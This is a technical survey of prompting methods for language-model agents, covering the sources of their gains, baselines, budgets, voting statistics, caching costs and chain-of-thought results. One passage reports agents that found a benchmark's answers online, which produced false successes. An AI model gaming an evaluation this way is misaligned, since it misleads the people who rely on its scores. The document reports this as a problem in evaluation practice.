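# Prompting Methods for Language-Model Agents: What They Share and When Their Gains Transfer

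## What the methods are and what they share

A prompting method changes what a language-model agent does by changing the text its model reads. It leaves the model's weights, the numbers set during training, unchanged. Some methods only add a sentence to an instruction, while others are programs that call a model dozens of times, have it criticise its own drafts, or have several copies of it debate before giving an answer. The main families are step-by-step reasoning, reasoning between actions, planning, self-reflection, role prompts, debate and teams of agents. Most were introduced with a measured gain on some set of test tasks, and anyone building an agent has to judge whether that gain would transfer, that is, appear again on another task or with a newer model.

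### The agent loop

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that the software stores as integers. The model computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. Picking at random according to those probabilities is called sampling, and it means the same model can give different answers to the same question. The prompt is the text given to the model. It may include in-context examples, which are solved cases that show the model what to do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example prompt that lists a few words with their French translations and ends on "cheese", which the model should complete with "fromage". A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens, input and output together, that one call can hold.

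Van Duijn and colleagues describe a language model as a function without memory, so if an earlier answer matters to a later call, someone has to put it into the new prompt. An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it reads a situation, acts through tools, reads the result and continues. The scaffold is the program around the model that builds each prompt, including any earlier answers that matter, runs the tools and decides when to call the model again.

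*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's message. The model's output is either a reply to the user, which ends the loop, or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list files. For a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The prompt grows with each call, and one turn can contain hundreds of calls, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once the prompt passes a set length.

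A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A reasoning model is a model trained, usually by reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good outcomes), to write out long reasoning before it answers. Such a model does some of what the early prompting methods asked for without being prompted, which is one reason to distrust old results.

### One task under five methods

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer-service benchmark in which a second language model plays the customer. Its airline part has 50 tasks, 13 database and support tools, and a written policy. The score depends on whether the booking database ends in the one correct state and whether the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed.

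Suppose a customer booked a basic economy ticket three days ago, without insurance, and now wants to fly a day later. Under the airline's policy, an agent may not change the flights on a basic economy booking. It may move any booking to another cabin if the customer pays the difference. It may cancel a booking within 24 hours of purchase or if the airline has cancelled the flight; otherwise, a basic economy customer needs insurance and a reason the insurance covers. The booking software does not check the rules on changes and cancellations, so it will carry out a forbidden one if the agent requests it.

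An agent with no special method looks up the booking and then immediately makes a tool call or replies. Chain-of-thought prompting asks for intermediate reasoning steps, or shows examples of them, so that the agent writes out its reasoning first: the cabin is basic economy, flights in that cabin can't be changed, the 24 hours have passed, and there is no insurance, so it should decline. When the agent writes out its reasoning before each action, the method is reasoning between actions.

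In a planning method, the model first writes a list of steps, which either a second call or the same agent then carries out. The steps might be to find the booking, search the next day's flights, quote the price, get confirmation, and make the change. That plan is wrong because the model wrote it before the prompt included the cabin. A plan with "check the fare rules" as its second step would do better, as would an agent that rewrites its plan after looking up the booking.

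With self-reflection, the model drafts an offer to move the customer to the later flight, checks the draft against the policy and revises it. This is intrinsic self-correction if the model has only its own output to work from. If the prompt also includes a test result, a tool output or a person's correction, the model is using external feedback. In another version, the agent fails the whole task, writes down what went wrong and starts again. Yao and colleagues did not test that version because a real agent gets only one chance to serve a customer, and they thought planning might be too slow for a live conversation. They based both judgements on the setting rather than on measurements.

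A role prompt gives the model a persona to adopt, such as a senior ticketing agent with twenty years' experience of fare rules. This description contains no facts about the specific booking or airline.

In multi-agent debate, several model instances answer, read one another's answers and revise over several rounds, and a vote or a judge settles the outcome. Here one copy might decline, while another proposes upgrading the customer to economy and then changing the flight, since each step is allowed on its own. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, audited a later version of the benchmark and found no rule in the policy on whether an agent may combine the two steps, or on whether it may cancel and rebook. Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on gaps like these. When the maintainers revised the tasks, they allowed the upgrade route in one and refused it in another, although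 the same clause governs both. The copies cannot find the missing rule by debating, because it is not in anything they read, so someone at the airline would have to supply it.

### The common form

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, write several of these procedures in one notation. Let x be the task, y the final answer and z any text that comes in between. The model with its fixed weights gives each answer to the bare task a probability p(y | x). A prompting method puts p(y | x, z) in its place, the probability of the answer once z also stands in the prompt. If z comes in two pieces, the whole run has the probability

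p(z₁, z₂, y | x) = p(z₁ | x) · p(z₂ | x, z₁) · p(y | x, z₁, z₂)

and longer runs simply add factors. For step-by-step reasoning, z is the working. For planning it is the plan, for reflection the first answer followed by the criticism, and for debate the answers of the other copies. Li and colleagues treat each agent in a team as a model plus a role-specific prompt, so five agents may be five prompts to one model.

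The formula needs one extension for agents, because some pieces of z come from outside the model. The booking record comes from the database, and the reply comes from the customer. For those pieces, whatever the outside world returns replaces the model's probability.

The probability of a right answer under a method is then an average over all the possible texts z, weighted by how likely each one is. A method helps when the z it usually produces raises the probability of the right answer, and hurts when a confident but mistaken z lowers it. This is nearly true by definition. The formula covers almost anything one can do to a prompt, and it gives no reason to expect that a particular z will help.

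### Four possible sources of gain

There seem to be four such reasons: more computation, new information, selection among candidates, and a changed starting point for the model's predictions. This division is a way to organize the evidence, not an established theory, and the categories overlap. Parts of it have precedents. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) separates changing the input so that the model proposes better answers from using a verifier to choose among its proposals. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods that run after training, lists a shift in the distribution of outputs, extra computation and outside information among the reasons for using them.

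Computation matters because a model does a roughly fixed amount of it per token. Two hundred tokens of working before the answer mean two hundred more passes through the network, and each pass can use the tokens produced by earlier ones. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) distinguishes three forms of this extra work: independent samples, a single longer line of thought, and several lines of thought that each draw on the others. All three use extra tokens, but only the last involves communication.

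New information is whatever the answer depends on that was not in the prompt before, such as the cabin class in the booking record. Text that the model derives from its own prompt cannot add any. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give the formal argument for teams of agents. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that a team derives from C. Then

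I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The consequence for error rates is easy to see. Take any rule that guesses the answer from the messages. A single agent that holds C could produce the same messages itself and apply the same rule, so its lowest achievable error rate is no higher than the team's.

The weak point of this argument is the word "achievable", which assumes an ideal reader of C. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered prompts. Tran and Kiela grant that once a single agent uses its context badly enough, a team that filters and structures the material may recover more of it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar result for agents that all receive the same input, but cautions that writing messages is still computation, even though the messages hold no new information. The theorem therefore doesn't settle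 whether debate beats other uses of the same tokens. Messages can add information when agents hold different evidence. In his example, three agents each hold one random bit, and the answer is whether the number of ones is odd. Any two bits reveal nothing about the answer, but all three together determine it.

Selection means producing several candidates and keeping one, chosen by a majority vote over independent answers (self-consistency), by a judge or by a test. It needs candidates that differ and a selector that tends to prefer the right ones. Yao and colleagues compare two measures that show how much the selector can matter. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If an agent succeeds in three of four trials at a task, every pair of trials contains a success, so pass@2 is 1, but only three of the six pairs contain two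 successes, so pass^2 is 0.5. A perfect selector would make that agent reliable, while without one the customer gets whichever attempt the agent happened to produce.

The starting point is the set of probabilities the model begins with. A persona, a change of tone or a request to think step by step can change it without adding facts about the task. In-context examples can change it by showing the desired format, and they may also add facts.

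| Method | Intermediate text z | More computation | New information | Selection among candidates | Changed starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | The model's working | Yes | No | No | Yes, through the request or examples |
| Reasoning between actions | Working and tool results | Yes | Yes, from the tools | No | Yes |
| Planning | A list of steps | Yes | Only if tool results lead to a new plan | Only if the agent compares several plans | Yes |
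| Intrinsic self-correction | A draft and the model's criticism of it | Yes | No | Weakly, between draft and revision | Yes |
| Revision with external feedback | A draft and a test result or correction | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the test decides which version stands | Slightly |
| Role prompt | A description of a persona | Hardly any | No | No | Yes |
| Multi-agent debate | Other instances' answers | Yes | Only if the instances differ in evidence or model | Yes, in the final vote or judgement | Slightly |
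| Team of agents | Messages between agents | Yes | Only if agents reach different sources | If one agent checks another | Yes, through the roles |

The entries describe what a method could draw on, and experiments are needed to show how much it draws on each. The entries also depend on what the method is compared with. An agent that acts without written reasoning also receives tool results, so when an agent that reasons between actions outperforms it, access to tools cannot explain the difference, though better-chosen tool calls might.

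### Why the source of a gain bears on transfer

When a method's gain comes from extra computation, other ways of using that computation may work as well. If debate helps because it uses ten times the tokens, then ten samples and a vote might help as much, or one longer chain of reasoning, or a reasoning model that already uses that many. Such a gain should therefore shrink when methods are compared at a matched budget, where each may use the same amount of a stated resource, and again when the underlying model improves. Welleck and colleagues anticipated this possibility in 2024, writing that models may become so good at some tasks that a single output is enough.

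No amount of thinking can replace missing information, such as the cabin class of a booking that the agent has not looked up. A gain from supplying information should therefore survive a change of model as long as the new model lacks the same facts, but it does not transfer to a task where no tool, test or person can supply the missing facts. The model must also be able to use the information. When Yao and colleagues removed the airline policy from the prompt, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, while that of the weaker GPT-3.5 fell only from 10.8% to 9.6%. The stronger model benefited more from the policy, which is the reverse of what one would expect for a gain from computation.

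Selecting the best of several attempts carries over to tasks where extra attempts do no harm and there is a way to identify the good ones, such as writing programs that can be tested. It mostly does not carry over to live bookings because, although an agent can draft five replies and send one, it cannot change a reservation five ways and keep the best.

There is least reason to expect gains to transfer when they come from changing a model's starting point, because each round of training changes where the next model starts. A phrase may correct habits in one model that its successor doesn't have.

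Published gains usually come from several of these sources at once. A coding agent that revises its program after a failed test uses more computation and receives new information. If it keeps whichever version passes, it also benefits from selection. An experimenter would have to give the agent the same number of attempts with the test result hidden from it to measure what the result contributes.

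## Setting a baseline and an equal budget

Before adding a prompting method, a developer needs to know how well the agent performs without it and how well it would perform if the same resources went into something simpler. The developer first writes the shortest prompt that states the task, runs it several times on every test task and reads the failures, recording the calls, input tokens, generated tokens, time and money used. The developer then adds the method and compares it with a simple alternative given the same budget.

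### The baseline prompt

The baseline is the shortest prompt that states the whole task. For the airline agent, it contains the policy, the tool descriptions and the format of the final answer. It leaves out advice on how to think, personas and worked examples, because these are part of the methods being tested. When in-context examples lower a model's score, including them in the baseline makes whatever the experimenter adds next look more effective than it is.

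Reading the baseline's logs can show what a method would have to fix, which the score alone doesn't. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to search 1,634 agent logs from three benchmarks. In roughly 40% of the failed tasks, the agent ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file. On two of the benchmarks, the final answer broke an explicit instruction in over 60% of failures, a problem that a clearer prompt might well fix.

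The team also identified false successes in the logs. In eight cases, agents had found the benchmark's answers online. One scaffold for τ-bench, the airline benchmark, included real test cases in its in-context examples, and the team discarded that scaffold's results after paying for the runs.

### Prompt format and answer extraction

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. They changed only the character separating the in-context examples, trying 30 in all. The gap between the best and worst scores was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?".

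The gap between the best and worst scores grows with the number of characters tried. GPT-4o's scores had a mean of 69.3% and a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so most characters lowered the score far less than the question mark did. That standard deviation is still larger than the gain one would hope for from many prompting methods. Naming the separator in the prompt raised Qwen's average by 14.2 points.

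Some of this variation comes from the scoring program. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 differently worded prompts. When they scored Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, by the probabilities it gave to the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Scoring probably doesn't explain all the variation, though. Su and colleagues found that separating the examples in a lookup task with a line break instead of a space led Llama's network to put 25% more weight on the relevant entry.

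Average scores can also hide large differences on individual questions. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and asked every question 100 times per prompt. GPT-4o scored 61 percentage points higher on one question when the prompt began with "please" than when it began with "I order you", and 63 points lower on another, but the difference disappeared when averaged over the whole set.

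Removing the sentence that prescribed the answer's format had a more consistent effect. The share of questions that the model got right in all 100 runs fell by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o mini, while the share it got right in a majority of runs barely changed. So the sentence hardly affected which answer the model usually gave, but it did affect how often the model strayed from that answer, or perhaps how often the scoring program failed to read it. We can't tell which from these figures.

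A new method usually changes the length and shape of the output, which can affect whether its answers are read correctly. When comparing methods, it is safest to fix the answer format for all of them and count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), one model appeared to give 20 different answers on a four-option test until the analysis excluded responses that matched no option.

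### One success or every success

Repeated runs raise the question of what counts as solving a task: one success in k attempts (pass@k) or k out of k (pass^k). If an agent succeeds in s of n runs at a task, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The experimenter computes these for each task and then averages over tasks.

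The order of those operations matters. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@8 and a pass^8 of 60%. An agent with a 60% chance of solving each task has a pass@8 of 99.9% and a pass^8 of 1.7%. With one run per task, both would score about 60%. A method that picks out good attempts could greatly improve the second agent's score but not the first's.

Meincke and colleagues found large gaps of this kind even at temperature zero, the setting that makes sampling least random. GPT-4o's score was 17.7 percentage points lower when a question counted as correct only if the model got it right in all 100 runs, rather than in a majority of them. A coding agent that can test its programs may reasonably aim for pass@k, while an airline would care about pass^k.

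### Self-consistency as the simplest use of a larger budget

Self-consistency takes a vote over independent answers, so it needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or option letters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the results that made the method popular. Voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

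Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. A majority of nine is right when at least five samples are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(9, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 5 to 9

When a model chooses between two answers and each of nine independent samples is correct with probability p, the majority vote is correct with probability 0.733 for p = 0.6 and 0.267 for p = 0.4. Voting therefore raises accuracy when the model is usually right and lowers it when the model is usually wrong. With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers.

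Real questions differ in difficulty, and this can make voting lower overall accuracy. Suppose a model, again choosing between two options, is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. Its average is still 60%. A vote of nine raises accuracy to 99.9% on the easy half but lowers it to 9.9% on the hard half, so overall accuracy falls to about 55%. As the number of samples grows, overall accuracy approaches 50%, the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. We therefore can't tell from a 60% baseline alone whether voting will help.

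Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured the effect of voting on GPQA Diamond with two small models. A vote of 64 samples lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained a lot. Bahuguna also tried stopping early when at least three quarters of the first eight samples agreed. This gave almost the same accuracy as the full vote with 63% of the samples for Qwen and 71% for Llama. Checking for agreement therefore reduced the number of samples needed, but it did not identify the questions where voting does harm.

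*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for the loss from correlated votes. If any two of N votes have correlation ρ, they vary together as much as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes would. At a correlation of 0.2, nine votes are worth about three and a half, and no number of votes is worth more than five.

Mixing different models removes only some of the correlation between their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote also gave weak models the same weight as the best one, so shared errors may not explain the whole shortfall. *Correlated Errors in Large Language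 Models* (2025) found that errors overlap most among accurate models and among models from the same developer, which are the models that people building agents are likely to combine.

Voting over sampled answers helps newer models less. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that the gains level off early and that accuracy sometimes drops at high sample counts. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, which keeps the weights the same. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On 500 competition mathematics problems, that likelihood rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model.

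That should make voting less useful, and in absolute terms it was. On those problems, going from one sample to eight raised reasoning models' scores by 1.1 points and other models' by 3.5. But the reasoning models had less headroom (the share of tasks the baseline gets wrong), and both groups recovered a quarter of theirs. Reasoning does concentrate errors, but it also leaves fewer questions in doubt, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

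A plain vote is a fair baseline for more elaborate methods, but an experimenter has to measure how much the vote itself improves results on the task at hand.

### What an agent loop costs

Because the scaffold sends the history again at every step, the total input grows faster than the number of steps. Let c be the number of tokens in the starting prompt, a the number that each step adds (the model's output plus the tool result) and T the number of steps. The first call reads c tokens, the second c + a, and the last c + (T − 1)a. The total input is

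Tc + aT(T − 1)/2

With c = 4,000, a = 1,000 and T = 20, the total is 80,000 + 190,000 = 270,000 tokens. Doubling T to 40 steps would raise the total to 940,000 tokens, about three and a half times as many.

Suppose a method adds 200 tokens of reasoning to each step and the scaffold keeps them in the prompt. The model generates only 4,000 more tokens, but a becomes 1,200 and the input rises to 308,000 tokens. The model processes each extra token again nine or ten times on average.

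With prompt caching, the provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges less when the next call begins with the same text. In the original example, only 23,000 of the 270,000 input tokens are new, and the other 247,000 are repeats. According to Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million generated tokens. Writing to the five-minute cache costs $2.50 per million tokens, and reading from it costs $0.20. The table assumes that the model generates 300 of the 1,000 tokens per step and that every repeated token is read from the cache.

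| | Plain loop | 200 more tokens of reasoning per step |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 270,000 | 308,000 |
| Generated tokens | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Bill without caching | $0.60 | $0.72 |
| Bill with caching | $0.17 | $0.22 |

Caching cuts the plain loop's bill by more than two thirds. It also raises the added reasoning's share of the bill from 19% to 34%, because the discount applies only to input.

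Measured savings are similar. In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) ran a web research agent with a 10,000-token starting prompt for 40 sessions under each caching arrangement. The best arrangement for each model cut cost by 41% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 80% with GPT-5.2.

The uncached comparison used a random identifier at the start of the prompt to prevent cache hits. A timestamp there would prevent them by accident, as would a planning method that keeps an updated plan at the top, since every revision changes the text that all later tokens depend on. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that the five-minute cache lifetime runs from the start of a request. If the model takes four minutes to respond, the next call must start within about one minute to use the cache. Long reasoning or a slow customer can therefore make the agent lose the cache discount.

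### Choosing what to match

Experimenters who match budgets have to specify which resource they are matching. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) allowed each method at most 960 generated tokens per question. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, a vote over three samples typically used 26 to 117 tokens, depending on the model, while a debate used 422 to 518. They therefore call the limit a ceiling rather than a budget. To equalize actual token use, an experimenter would have to give the vote more samples until the two totals matched, then check the totals afterwards in case the scaffold let some runs exceed the limit.

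Dividing a budget among several samples can also leave the baseline badly configured and too easy to beat. In the same study, one call to Ministral 3 8B at temperature zero solved 90.7% of GSM8K problems, while a vote of three samples, each at temperature 0.7 with a 320-token limit, solved 74.7%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to the temperature. The shorter limit may also have contributed, since some samples contained no readable answer.

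Developers ultimately care about cost, but prices change. Kapoor and colleagues note in their leaderboard study that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. If an experimenter reports new input, cached input and generated tokens separately, readers can recalculate the cost later. Time also needs a separate column, because nine samples can run in parallel and take only as long as the slowest, while each step of an agent loop has to wait for the one before.

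### How many tasks a comparison needs

Both methods should attempt the same tasks, so that a hard task counts against both. McNemar's test for paired outcomes then compares the methods using only the tasks that one solves and the other fails. If the methods were equally good, each would solve about half of those tasks.

With Ministral on GSM8K, the single call and the vote disagreed on 30 of the 150 problems, and the single call won 27 of them. A fair coin would produce a split this uneven less than once in 100,000 tries. With Llama 3.1 8B on 300 MuSiQue questions, debate won 47 disagreements with the three-sample vote and lost 37. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time, so debate's lead of about three points is weak evidence that it works better than the vote.

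The same reasoning gives the sample size. Score each task +1 if only the new method solves it, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. If the methods disagree on a share d of tasks and the true difference is δ, these scores have mean δ and variance d − δ². To detect the difference at the usual 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning in four experiments out of five, the mean must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. That requires

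n ≈ 2.8² (d − δ²) / δ²

tasks. If the methods disagree on 20% of tasks and differ by 5 points, n is about 620. With separate tasks for each method and accuracies near 50%, it would take roughly 1,560 tasks per method.

Many benchmarks are much smaller. At the same rate of disagreement, the smallest difference that can be reliably detected is about 9 points on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and about 16 points on the 50 airline tasks. Repeating runs reduces the noise from sampling answers, but not the uncertainty from testing only 50 tasks. Althoubi therefore estimates uncertainty by resampling whole problems rather than individual answers.

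Testing many variants requires a stricter significance threshold. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by the model's confidence, in 280 combinations of weighting, model and benchmark. Five combinations beat the unweighted vote at the ordinary threshold, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance, and none did after correction for the number of tests. A researcher who had tried only one of those five might have published it as an improvement.

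### Cost in the evaluation of agents

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) made cost a prominent issue in agent research with *AI Agents That Matter*. They reran three published coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Their baseline called GPT-4 up to five times, raising the temperature slightly each time, until the program passed the example tests that came with the problem. The best agent was not significantly more accurate than the baseline, but two of the agents cost over 50% more and the third cost over 50 times more.

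The models and the benchmark are now outdated, and the team acknowledged that reflection and debugging might help on harder problems, but the design of the comparison is still worth copying. The baseline used the same example tests as the agents, so its success showed how much of their apparent gain could come from retrying against a test, without any written reflection.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, from largely the same group, extended the approach to 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. It plots accuracy against cost and marks the Pareto frontier, the set of agents for which no other agent is both cheaper and more accurate. The most expensive model reached the frontier on only one benchmark. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy. The models and prices date from September 2025, so the rankings are out of date,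 but the findings about scaffolds may last longer.

On web tasks, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so a baseline measured with one model is a poor guide to another. Kapoor and colleagues also report that Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and SeeAct with GPT-5 cost $171, for accuracies two points apart. Both the scaffold and the model changed, so the ninefold difference in cost can't be attributed to either one, although they present it as an effect of the scaffold. When they held the model fixed, scaffolds built for a specific benchmark beat a general-purpose scaffold in 9 of 12 comparisons on one benchmark and 11 of 12 on another, but the general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24.

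Careful comparison is expensive. At the cached prices above, one run of both loops on 620 tasks would cost about $240. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800. *DeltaSelect* (2026) reduces the expense by using earlier repeated trials to choose, within a fixed budget, the tasks that are most informative when run once. It then runs those tasks in the developer's own scaffold to check that the baseline leaves enough room for improvement. However, a gain on tasks chosen for their sensitivity probably overstates the gain on ordinary work.

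*ParetoSaddler* (2026) automatically optimizes scaffolds for quality and cost. It separately evaluates two aims, mapping the whole trade-off and finding the cheapest agent that meets a set quality. A developer who already knows how good the agent has to be needs only the second, and can compare what agents cost at a fixed success rate instead of comparing success rates at an equal budget.

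## Asking for step-by-step reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting is usually the easiest method to try, since it takes one added sentence or a few worked examples, plus the tokens the model uses to write out its reasoning. Researchers first reported its gains in 2022 and have since measured how much of them remains on other kinds of tasks and with later models.

### The two original forms

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, add written working to the in-context examples for the model to imitate. One example asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with five and buys two cans of three. In an ordinary prompt, the example's answer is just "The answer is 11." In a chain-of-thought prompt, the answer first works out that the cans hold six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model is then asked how many apples a cafeteria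 has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It answered 27 after the ordinary example, but after the worked example it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

Including eight worked examples in the prompt more than doubled the largest models' accuracy on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. This helped only models with around 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than when they answered without steps.

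*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) dropped the examples and called the model twice. The first prompt was the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model continued with its reasoning. The second prompt repeated the question and that reasoning, then added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completed with a number. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, this method raised accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%, and on MultiArith, a set of easier arithmetic problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%. For comparison, worked examples had raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 17.9% to about 57%.

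Eight worked examples still beat the single sentence on MultiArith, with 93.0% accuracy, but they had to suit the task. With examples from a commonsense quiz, accuracy was only 27.0%. The wording of the sentence mattered too. "Let's think" alone gave 57.5%, while "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, about the same as adding nothing. So the gain came from getting the model to write steps.

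Some of the reported gains came from the model giving answers in the expected form more often. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, asking for steps raised accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8% in one version of the experiment. Guessing would score about 50%, so most of the baseline's outputs were probably neither yes nor no. When Kojima and colleagues asked for the final answer with a plain "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without steps and 52.3% with them. On MultiArith, the gain was almost as large after the same change.

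### Why written steps can add computation

A language model's network is a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the one below. One pass goes through the same number of layers however long the prompt is, so it can carry out only a limited number of operations that each depend on the one before. A longer prompt only lets each layer do more work in parallel.

Written steps get around this limit because the software feeds each new token back in at the bottom of the stack. Counting one operation per layer, with L layers and T tokens of working, the longest possible chain of dependent operations grows from L to

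L(T + 1)

For a network with 80 layers, 200 tokens of working raise it from 80 to about 16,000.

Written steps should matter most in calculations where each step needs the result of the one before and there is no shortcut. Suppose a coin starts heads up and 200 people in turn either flip it or leave it alone. Following the coin from person to person takes 200 updates, but you can get the same answer by counting the flips and checking whether the number is odd. Many calculations have no such shortcut. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) cites theoretical results that written steps fundamentally extend what a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can compute.

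The top layer's result gets back to the bottom layer only as a token, so the written steps have to state the intermediate result. In a relevant test, Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots before answering, with as many dots as there were characters in the equation needed to solve the problem. Accuracy stayed at about the baseline, as one would expect if the steps have to record something. It also stayed at about the baseline when the model wrote its reasoning after the answer. The result with dots is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody had trained these models to use dots.

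The argument says what steps make possible. Whether a model writes correct ones is another matter.

### Where the gains appeared

Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that reported a total of 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought prompts and direct answers. Chain-of-thought prompts raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking objects), 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. Across all the other categories, the average score was 56.8 with chain-of-thought prompts and 56.1 with direct answers.

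The team then tested 14 models on 20 datasets it chose and found the same division. Gains on GSM8K reached 66.9 points, while commonsense questions and reading comprehension showed little or no gain. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the improvement came from questions where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign. Developers would find this hard to use as a rule, because they can't know in advance whether the model will write an equation.

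Step-by-step reasoning used more computation than direct answering in these comparisons. Sprague and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would give both the same amount, for instance by combining direct answers to several prompts. The 0.7-point gain outside mathematics and logic might well disappear in such a test. In arithmetic, voting among direct answers probably couldn't have replaced the steps, since text-davinci-002 was right only about one time in ten when it answered GSM8K problems directly.

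To see which part of the work the steps help with, the team had models translate each problem into a Python program or a set of logical formulas. The model then answered at once, worked through the translation in writing, or handed it to software to run. Translating the problem helped little by itself. Working through the translation in writing helped much more, and running it with software worked best in most settings.

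So written steps mainly help a model carry out calculations, which ordinary software does better. An airline agent with access to a calculator should use it to compute the fare difference. Checking a booking against several written conditions is closer to the logic tasks, where written steps brought moderate gains.

### Where steps lowered accuracy

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested chain-of-thought prompting on six tasks where psychologists had found that people do worse when they put their thinking into words. The prompting clearly hurt models' performance on three of them.

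In one task, the model saw 15 strings of letters generated by a hidden set of rules and judged whether a new string followed the same rules. Writing out steps lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 87.5% to 64.4% (guessing would give 50%). Of the seven other models, six lost roughly 2 to 9 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant change. The largest drop in the paper, 36.3 points, is from GPT-4o answering directly to OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons first. These are different models, so the reasoning may not account for the whole drop.

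In another task, the model had to find a second picture of the same person among similar faces. Accuracy fell in all six models when they were asked to reason step by step, significantly in five, and GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 64.0% to 51.2%.

The third task shows most clearly how step-by-step reasoning can do harm. Models learned to sort ten vehicles into two classes, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the class for eight of the ten, while the licence plate identified each vehicle. GPT-4o learned the whole list in 2.9 rounds on average when it answered directly. When it reasoned step by step, it took 12.5 rounds and often never finished, because it kept writing down the rule that worked for eight vehicles and then following it. When the experimenters told it to match licence plates, it no longer did worse with step-by-step reasoning than with direct answers.

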